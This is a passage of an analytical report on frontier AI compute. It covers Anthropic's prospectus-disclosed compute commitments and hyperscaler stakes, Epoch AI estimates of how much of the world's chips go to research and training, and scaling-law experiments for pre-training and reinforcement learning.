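Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's minimums add up to $269.4 billion, between 33 and 34 percent of the total that Tom's Hardware calculated. That total combines the minimums with a maximum for SpaceXAI and an estimate of $125–150 billion for later TPU capacity, so it doesn't show that the hyperscalers will supply a third of Anthropic's future compute. Anthropic may spend more than the minimums and much less than the maximum, and the TPU estimate depends on how much capacity the providers make available and on what terms. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against reading a similar $807 billion estimate, by MarketWatch, as a measure of fixed liabilities.

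The hyperscalers' share is larger in a narrower total that counts only the Broadcom leases and the three hyperscalers' minimums. Anthropic can get out of these payments only if something goes wrong on the counterparty's side or there is a default. They come to $430.6 billion, and the three hyperscalers account for 63 percent of that.

The hyperscalers' share also grows if it includes chips they designed. Google designed the TPUs that Anthropic leases through Broadcom and those Anthropic expects from 2028. All the TPU deals plus the Amazon and Microsoft contracts make up about 71 percent of the full total. This count overstates what the hyperscalers' data centers contribute, because Anthropic will run some of these chips in buildings that other companies provide. But deals outside the hyperscalers' clouds can still depend on a hyperscaler for chip design.

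Anthropic's minimum payments work out at $11 billion a year to Amazon, about $16 billion to Google and about $7 billion to Microsoft, or roughly $33 billion together. SpaceXAI's machines will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceXAI has delivered them all. In 2027 SpaceXAI, which is not one of the four hyperscalers, could therefore receive more from Anthropic than the combined yearly minimums of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The hyperscalers' contracts run longer, so their share should be larger in the 2030s, after the present SpaceXAI deal ends.

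Anthropic's own total is higher than the one in the table and has grown quickly. CNA reported in September that a confidential draft of the prospectus listed at least $518 billion of planned spending with six partners, about 80 percent of which could not be canceled or had to be paid regardless of use. Purchase commitments and leases came to $895.4 billion in the amended prospectus of 2 November and $900.9 billion in the version of 10 November. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that the November totals leave out $150–175 billion in possible payments under deals without fixed sums. Adding those would take the total above $1 trillion.

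Some of the growth comes from counting more kinds of obligation, but individual deals have also grown. Between the draft and the public filing, Microsoft's minimum rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion and SpaceXAI's maximum from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion. Google's minimum rose from $111.1 billion to $114.5 billion and then, a week later, to $121.3 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic's purchase commitments, which exclude leases, rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion nine months later, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

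These sums show that frontier developers have claimed a large part of the new capacity. OpenAI accounted for nearly half of Microsoft's outstanding commercial contracts in January 2026. Amazon and Google have each signed deals with OpenAI or Anthropic worth at least $100 billion, and Oracle reportedly has too. Ordinary business customers rarely commit to spending on this scale.

### Neutral sellers with stakes in the race

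The hyperscalers present themselves as offering customers a choice. Amazon's Bedrock carries models from competing developers, and Google sells Claude alongside its own Gemini. Microsoft added Claude to its cloud in November 2025, making Claude the only frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*. Oracle offers other companies' models, including Google's, and has described its policy as "chip neutrality," meaning it will buy whichever processors its customers want.

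The claim is accurate but incomplete. A hospital that wants to use Claude can buy it from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the three compete for its business. But a company that sells every model can still have a strong interest in how much compute the models' developers receive. The table lists the hyperscalers' main interests in frontier AI.

| Hyperscaler | Interest in OpenAI | Interest in Anthropic | Own models |
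|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about 27% in October 2025 | investment of up to $5bn announced in 2025, and shares bought alongside the stock market listing | MAI |
| Amazon | up to $50bn announced in February 2026 | over $100bn at the listing price | Nova |
| Google | no announced stake | over $100bn at the listing price | Gemini |
| Oracle | partner in Stargate | no announced stake | no frontier model |

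Microsoft valued its stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion in October 2025, but OpenAI has since sold more shares, which reduces Microsoft's percentage. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the values of Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic, based on the $83 a share at which Anthropic sold its stock. Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and the chipmaker TSMC together bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares privately at the same time. All six supply Anthropic with compute or make the chips it uses.

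Mint reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and has an option to invest $20 billion more. Amazon earns rent on its machines whether the customer is a bank or Anthropic, but if renting to Anthropic helps it do well, Amazon's stake also gains value. A cloud company with a stake in a frontier developer therefore has a reason to send it scarce machines, even if other customers would pay the same price. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether Amazon has done so, since it does not publish how it allocates capacity among customers.

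The stakes do not give the hyperscalers control. Amazon can own no more than 12 percent of Anthropic, its shares carry no votes, and it has no board seat or board observer. The prospectus describes holders of Anthropic's non-voting Class N stock as "primarily strategic business partners." A hyperscaler with a non-voting stake can profit from Anthropic's growth but cannot order it to train a larger model.

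Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It adds that they could learn about its plans from what it buys. Companies list such risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not mean that a supplier has done either. Anthropic is nonetheless acting on these risks. Under a strategy called Anthropic Direct, it has begun leasing compute from partners that will find the land and power and manage the data centers.

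Amazon and Microsoft have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have little reason to want either one to drop out. Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) makes a similar point about Microsoft, which now sells compute to Anthropic and so benefits whether Anthropic or OpenAI pulls ahead. In the contest model, equal terms for both rivals produced the most compute, so a hyperscaler that sells to everyone could still affect the pace of the race.

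Prices would be better evidence than stakes, but the published sums do not include the price of a chip-hour. Anthropic's prospectus gives a clue. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss partly to $5.0 billion of compute rented on short contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year agreements. A developer that promises years of spending gets a better price than one that buys at short notice. Any customer willing to commit can get the discount, but few companies outside frontier AI can promise $100 billion.

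The same $5.0 billion is also evidence that substitutes existed in 2026, although they were expensive. Anthropic found that much compute on short notice, and it was nearly as much as the $5.6 billion the company spent on compute in the whole second quarter, a figure Forlini takes from the prospectus.

### Commitments as a pressure to grow

A minimum purchase commitment obliges a company to pay even if demand falls short of its forecast. When Anthropic signs for compute that will arrive in 2028, it must have enough customers by then to pay for it, and it tells investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." But about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.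 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted future revenue in June, and it is trying to move more customers to long contracts with minimum spending.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026 and that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If the larger figure includes the smaller one, about $381 billion remains for the 39 months from October 2027, or $117 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. Its revenue would have to rise by more than 70 percent to cover that annual amount alone.

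That may not be difficult, given that revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter. Anthropic also has time, because it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice what it owes in the first year, and has since sold more shares. thezvi, a newsletter that reviewed the prospectus in detail, notes that Anthropic still has most of the money it has ever raised. The commitments would become a heavy burden only if growth slowed sharply for a year or more.

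If Anthropic's revenue falls short, it could be left with less funding and more expensive debt. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's rent in convertible notes, which are debt that the holder can exchange for shares. The notes carry 9 percent interest, which accumulates rather than being due in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic misses the agreement's revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent and Broadcom can convert the notes at 85 percent of the market price (UA.News, *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*). Google can also make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets.

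Amazon's financing gives Anthropic a more direct incentive to add computing capacity. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in installments of $5 billion, each of which depends on Anthropic reaching a specified amount of capacity, regardless of its revenue. Of the terms Anthropic has disclosed, this comes closest to a hyperscaler paying a developer to grow faster.

It is less obvious that pressure to earn more money speeds up research. A developer can raise revenue by serving more customers with the model it already has, and in a bad year it might take machines away from research to do so. But customers can switch to a rival with a better model, so a developer that stopped improving would probably lose revenue before long. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's central plan is to have AI systems help build their successors, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its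 rivals if the plan fails. A company that holds this view expects research to bring in the money for its rent.

The commitments also make slowing down more expensive. If Anthropic delayed training its next model for a year because it judged the model too dangerous, it would still owe Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. It could use the idle machines to serve customers, if it had enough of them, or for safety research, which would bring in little revenue. It could give notice to SpaceXAI, which would shrink part of its compute bill within months, but the three hyperscalers' minimums would not shrink.

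Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he plans for this danger. At a conference in December 2025, he explained that buying too little compute would send customers to competitors and buying too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay. He said the company bases its commitments on a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its expectations. If it still does, the minimums should strain the company only if growth is much worse than it thinks likely. But Anthropic's purchase commitments have grown more than fivefold since he spoke, and it has not published the forecasts behind them.

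### Promises and working machines

Anthropic told investors that it pays for most of its compute as it becomes available, so large parts of its $900.9 billion depend on suppliers finishing their work. Some of these projects are at an early stage. Of the $41.3 billion that Anthropic expects to pay Lambda, $34.9 billion depends on Lambda securing a lease on the building. Nscale can bill Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. These clauses protect Anthropic from paying for missing machines, and they show that it considers late or failed delivery a real possibility.

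A commitment in dollars is also a poor measure of compute. Amazon's minimum runs until 2036, and a dollar that Anthropic spends in 2035 should buy far more operations than one it spends in 2026, because chips are likely to become much faster. The prospectus gives no figures in gigawatts or chips for most of the deals, so converting the total into H100-equivalents requires guessing at future prices.

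The contracts also do not reserve machines for training. Anthropic runs all its work on one pool of compute, and the prospectus does not break down future capacity by purpose. Mint reports that Amazon's Rainier data centers are dedicated to Anthropic for both training and running its models, but this does not show how many of the chips are used to develop the next version of Claude.

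## Estimates of use: how much capacity goes to frontier research and training

Estimating how much working capacity, as opposed to promised capacity, goes into developing frontier models requires knowing who uses the world's AI chips and for what. Few companies publish either. Epoch AI has assembled the fullest estimates by combining scattered company disclosures with press reports and its own records of large data centers.

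### From electric power to a number of chips

Epoch AI counts the compute a developer uses, whoever owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their machines, so counting by owner would list those machines under Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Google also owns far more compute than Google DeepMind uses, because it rents chips to outside customers, including Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) compares chips in H100-equivalents, based on their peak number of 8-bit operations, low-precision arithmetic common in AI.

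OpenAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed the electric power of the data centers it uses, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. How much compute that power supports depends on the chips. An H100, with its share of the other equipment, draws about 1,450 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts and performs about 2.5 times as many operations. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would power 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all its chips were H100s and 2.3 million if all were GB200s.

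Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) narrows this range by running the calculation many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. It also allows a small chance that the 1.9 gigawatts include cooling and other building services. The median result is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and 90 percent of the results fall between 1.25 million and 2.19 million.

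Epoch AI checked the power-based estimates against spending. It estimated the size of a developer's fleet by dividing the developer's yearly spending rate by the cost of renting one H100-equivalent for a year. At the end of 2024, Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $3.6 billion a year. At $1.95 an hour, or about $17,100 a year for each H100-equivalent, that paid for roughly 209,000 of them. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the same method gives 1.64 million, close to the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending gives 506,000 and power gives 384,000. OpenAI disclosed the power figures itself, and journalists reported the spending, so the close match for 2025 is better evidence for the method of converting power and spending into chips than for the power and spending figures themselves.

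The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Epoch AI starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and OpenAI may have reasons to misstate a competitor's capacity. One independent check supports an estimate of more than a million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2 chips, another Amazon site probably served Anthropic too, and Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere.

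A second check, based on cloud spending, fits less well. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42 percent of OpenAI's $16.3 billion, yet the memo put its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. Anthropic's accounts give some support to the first explanation. Its compute bill was $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and $4.38 billion for the first nine months, according to the research firm Sacra. Spending therefore rose from an average of less than $1.2 billion a quarter in the first half to more than $2 billion in the third quarter.

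### Five developers' share of the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers in December 2025. The last column of the table shows each median divided by 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's reference figure for all AI compute operating worldwide at the time.

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of world compute |
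|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |
| Together | about 6,130,000 | | 38% |

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because neither Google nor Meta discloses how it divides its chips between frontier AI and other work.

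The world total is also uncertain. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the operating stock at 16 million if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two. It concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of operating compute and that the five developers probably used less than half. It describes these estimates as more tentative than Epoch's usual data.

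With the later medians, OpenAI and Anthropic account for 18 percent of a total of 16 million, or 24 percent if the total is 12 million. The five account for 51 percent of the lower total, so the claim that they used less than half is wrong if chips typically took six months to come into use.

Most of the other compute went to work that has little to do with frontier AI. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute. About half of Google's serves its cloud business, and many of Meta's chips run the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. Smaller AI companies, users of freely downloadable models, and researchers working on images, biology and robotics also use some of it. Some of the other compute does run frontier models, because Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to its own customers. Counting that compute would raise OpenAI's total by up to about a quarter,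 an increase of less than 3 percent of the world's stock.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that depend on rented machines, were therefore using at most a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This weakens the first step in the argument for acceleration by proxy, that the hyperscalers' building adds to frontier developers' compute. Two further calculations make that step look stronger.

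During 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together added about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's median estimates. If the world's operating compute tripled that year, as the stock of chips sold did, it grew by about 10.7 million H100-equivalents. In that case, the two developers took about 22 percent of the new capacity, compared with the 11 percent of existing capacity they held a year earlier.

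A small share of the world's compute can be a large share of what one cloud company has built. Amazon had deployed about 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, which would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. If half of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts ran on Trainium2, Anthropic used about 58 percent of those chips.

Epoch AI published these estimates in September 2026, but they describe December 2025, and the world's stock of AI computing power has grown a great deal since. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is multiplying by about 2.5 each year, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to about 2 million H100s (Epoch AI, *Leading AI companies*), more than OpenAI's whole fleet in December 2025.

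The two developers' share has probably risen too. Epoch AI's Josh You (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. But growth in spending overstates growth in compute when prices rise. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra, and about half of that went to the expensive short-term rentals that pushed it into a loss.

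### Research against customers

OpenAI's 2024 split between research and inference comes from documents it gave investors that September, which journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, a cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years." Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings the research spending to $2 billion, and estimated total research compute, including training, at about $5 billion.

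On that estimate, 74 percent of OpenAI's compute spending went on research. The share would be 77 percent if OpenAI spread the cost over three years instead, and 69 percent if it did not spread the cost at all, so the assumption matters little. A bigger worry is that the documents predate the last quarter of 2024 and rely on projections for that quarter.

In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI. Its reported cloud bill rose from about $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion, so research spending rose from about $5 billion to $8 billion. Most of the increase went to inference and only about a third to research.

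Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. Tom's Hardware worked out the following division from its prospectus.

| Anthropic's compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33bn | $8.95bn |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02bn (44%) | $2.38bn (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12bn (5%) | $0.64bn (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20bn (51%) | $5.93bn (66%) |

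About 70 percent of the increase in Anthropic's spending between the two periods went to training, research and internal use. Figures for all of 2025 fall between those for the two halves. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference, a 60-40 split, based on press reports that it treats as somewhat speculative.

The two companies' categories do not match exactly. Anthropic's last row includes its employees' use of Claude, some of which may be ordinary office work rather than research, and no published figure separates the two. OpenAI also serves about a billion users, which may explain part of its growing inference bill.

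Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute." It could therefore have sold more inference in the first half of 2026, but it kept at least two-thirds of its compute for its own purposes. A company that turns away paying customers to keep its research running would probably put a good part of any extra compute into research. This is the most direct evidence so far for the second link, that developers use added compute to develop models, but it covers one company over six months.

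Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to the amended prospectus, as reported in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). It spent more in the third quarter than in the first half of the year. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026) cites a November Financial Times report that only about 25 percent of Anthropic's capacity serves paying customers, with the rest going to research and training. That is consistent with the 27 percent ceiling for the first half, but both figures may come from the same filing, so the Financial Times figure adds little confirmation.

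The short-term rentals complicate any estimate for the third quarter. Anthropic uses them when demand exceeds its capacity on long contracts, which suggests that customers caused the extra spending. But it runs all its machines as one pool, so renting chips to serve customers can also let it keep other chips on research that it would otherwise have had to move.

### Final training runs

AI companies spend most of their research compute on work other than training the models they release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final training runs made up 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6 percent at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

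MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their research spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each released model's final training run from the number of operations it used. They divided the operations by the chip's actual speed (its peak speed times the fraction of that peak a real run achieves) and multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price.

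Suppose a model took 10²⁵ operations to train on Nvidia H800 chips, which have a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual precision. At a quarter of peak speed, the run takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu vary the fraction of peak speed from 15 to 35 percent for ordinary training and the price from $1.50 to $3. Across those ranges, the same run could cost from $12 million to $56 million, so the percentages are much less precise than their decimal places suggest.

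MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. The researchers could only narrow its training cost to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent, but that is too low because the company's research spending still includes the work on Hailuo.

The percentages measure spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the operations performed than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, when researchers wait between runs or fix errors. OpenAI's figure is also from 2024, when GPT-4.5 was its largest run, and its practice may have changed since. The sample includes only three companies, and only one of them was at the frontier.

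OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra. If they were Blackwell chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s, 100,000 of them would equal 250,000 H100s, about a seventh of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The fleet has grown since, and a run occupies its machines for only part of the year, so the run probably took a few percent of OpenAI's compute over a full year. That is roughly consistent with the 5% expected if research takes half of the compute and final runs take a tenth of that half.

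Since experiments take so much of the budget, a shortage of compute may cost a developer new methods as well as a bigger model.

### A hundred units of compute

At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 11 percent of the world's operating AI compute and Anthropic about 7 percent. Because installation times are uncertain, a fair range for the two together is 15 to 20 percent. OpenAI put half of its compute into research and Anthropic about 60 percent, which comes to 5.5 and 4.5 percent of the world total. Of that combined 10 percent or so, final training runs took about 1 percent of the world total. If they had taken as large a share of research compute as at MiniMax, they would have used about 2 percent.

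The 100 units in this example are chips operating in December 2025, counted by peak speed. The split between research and inference comes from spending over all of 2025, and the share for final runs comes from OpenAI's spending in 2024. Applying shares of spending to chips assumes that a dollar bought the same amount of compute for each purpose. The result should be right to within a factor of about two for research and less reliable for final runs.

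Hyperscalers did not supply all 10 research units, since OpenAI also rented from CoreWeave. Google DeepMind's research compute would add to the total, but Google supplied that to itself. In 2025, acceleration by proxy therefore operated through at most about a tenth of the world's AI compute.

A small share also strengthens the replacement objection. Research compute is only 10 units in a market of 100, so a developer that lost its supplier could in principle outbid some users of the other 80. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have been doing something like this. Chip rental prices rose about 30 percent in early 2026, and Epoch AI names the two companies as the most likely cause. But many of the other chips belong to companies such as Meta that want them for their own use, and long contracts tie up others.

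### How customers pay for research

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion. After paying for serving customers, partners' fees and marketing, it kept about 66 percent, or $10.7 billion. All its other compute cost about $6.6 billion, so revenue from customers covered it. A year earlier, Anthropic kept about $23 million after the same expenses, while its other compute cost $1.3 billion, and investors had to cover the difference. Over the five quarters to the middle of 2026, Anthropic's compute costs fell from 251 percent of sales to 48 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026).

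OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the two companies' combined revenue at an annual rate of $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that developers regard inference mainly as a way to fund research. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* (Dwarkesh 2026), he repeats a joke that inference revenue exists to persuade investors to pay for bigger training runs. He adds that a developer that spent most of its compute on inference would be admitting that more training was no longer worth the cost. OpenAI's research spending rose by about 60 percent in 2025, although its even split between research and inference that year might look like a bad sign for progress by Patel's standard.

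Developers also raise money from investors. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of September, according to CNN Chile. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first constraint on the growth of frontier compute. Anthropic links its recent efficiency to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Revenue from 2026 may therefore fund research compute only in 2027 or 2028, unless the company rents at short notice at a higher price.

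In the short run, inference and research compete for the same chips. A new data center that OpenAI fills with customers lets it keep its other machines on research, and Anthropic's short-term rentals probably had the same effect. If the customers would not have come without the new machines, the developer gains revenue but no extra capacity for research. Developers also could not move some inference chips to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude for their own cloud customers on machines that Anthropic may not control. Epoch AI estimates that these machines made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

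### AI agents that do research

Developers also use trained models to help build new ones. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, write code and run experiments for the developers' researchers. This inference counts as research compute, and Anthropic's accounts include internal use of Claude under research and development.

OpenAI's researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers would pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Doubling every month for a year would mean a 4,000-fold increase, so the trend cannot last long, and we cannot tell from the growth rate alone how much of OpenAI's compute the agents use. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to the amended prospectus, as reported in Financial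 Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). But code is only one part of research, and people may still choose what Claude writes.

According to Rijo, Anthropic's amended prospectus warns that it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules. If agents speed up research, the distinction between chips for training and chips for inference will matter less, because a data center suited only to running models could contribute to the next model by running the agents that help develop it.

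Estimates in H100-equivalents, which count chips by their peak 8-bit speed, may also understate how much newer machines add to research that agents carry out. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute grew 2.6 times.

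## Experiments: what extra compute does for a model

At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were using roughly a tenth of the world's working AI compute to develop models. The effect of that compute on capability is easier to test than the other steps in the argument, because researchers can choose how much compute each model gets and keep everything else the same.

### How a scaling experiment works

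Researchers train a series of models, from very small to as large as their budget allows, using the same neural network design, training data and training software settings. They record the compute used to train each model and the model's error, plot error against compute, and fit a curve to the points. They use this curve, called a scaling law, to predict the error of models larger than any in the experiment.

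For language models, the error is the loss. At each point in a text, a model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over text it did not see in training. A loss of 3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5 percent, and a loss of 2 means about 14 percent.

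Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, ran the best-known early experiment of this kind, mostly at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was one of them. They trained Transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The models ranged from 768 parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to 1.5 billion, and the training sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. On a graph with logarithmic axes, loss fell in a straight line as compute rose, so the two follow a power law:

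L = a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss and C is the compute. The constant a depends on the data, and b sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues estimated b at about 0.05. At that value, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. A hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21 percent, and halving it would take about a million times the compute.

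Each added chip therefore helps less than the one before, as *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) points out. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 takes 9 more units, while going from 10 to 100 takes 90 more and gives the same percentage cut. But a developer that multiplies its compute by the same factor every year gets the same percentage cut every year. If training compute tripled annually, as OpenAI's spending on compute has, a tenfold increase would take about two years.

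### A corrected recipe

Kaplan and colleagues also advised that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Companies followed this advice, and most large models of the next two years trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of their size.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that Kaplan and colleagues' advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as much of each. Kaplan and colleagues had set up every run for the same number of tokens, which made shorter training look worse than it was. Most of their models were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

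Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new recipe by training a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, and it trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It did better on a wide range of tests and, because it was smaller, took less compute to run. Many developers had been wasting part of their compute, so correcting the method gave them a gain that would otherwise have required more chips.

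Their formula for the loss also has a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. More compute shrinks only the other two terms. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated E at 1.9 for their data and found that the rest of the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093. By those estimates, a model with a loss of 2.9 has 1.0 above E. Ten times the compute would reduce that to 0.81, cutting the total loss by about 7 percent.

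Both recipes are now outdated. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoffmann's rule of roughly 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer that expects to serve many customers may prefer to train a small model, which is cheaper to run, on far more tokens than the rule recommends. Developers have also added reinforcement learning and long reasoning to pre-training, and each has its own scaling curve.

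Companies still run scaling experiments, partly to compare recipes. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes fitting a scaling law to a series of small models trained with the company's new pre-training method. Meta found that it could match the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. This is Meta's own claim, and a weak predecessor would make any improvement look larger.

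### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

The compute that developers spend on reinforcement learning has grown quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that it increased more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour), but this was only 3.75 percent of the model's pre-training compute.

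Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out what such compute buys. Most of their runs started from a model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They held back 1,000 problems, and every 100 training steps they had the model try each one 16 times and recorded how often it succeeded. A power law did not fit the results well. A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling, fitted better:

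R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the success rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For the best recipe, B was about 2, which gives the following pattern.

| Compute, as a multiple of M | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
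| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 8 | 98% |

Returns diminish sharply here. Doubling from M to 2M brings 30 percent of the possible gain, while doubling from 4M to 8M brings only about 4 percent. Past that point, more of the same training helps little, and a developer has to raise the maximum possible gain instead.

Several changes raised the estimated ceiling. In the basic recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer lifted it from 52 percent to 61 percent, but made little difference once other improvements were in place. Longer answers and larger batches of problems slowed early progress but led to a higher final score. A larger starting model also raised the final score. One of Meta's Llama 4 models, which is much bigger than the 8-billion-parameter model, overtook it using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute.

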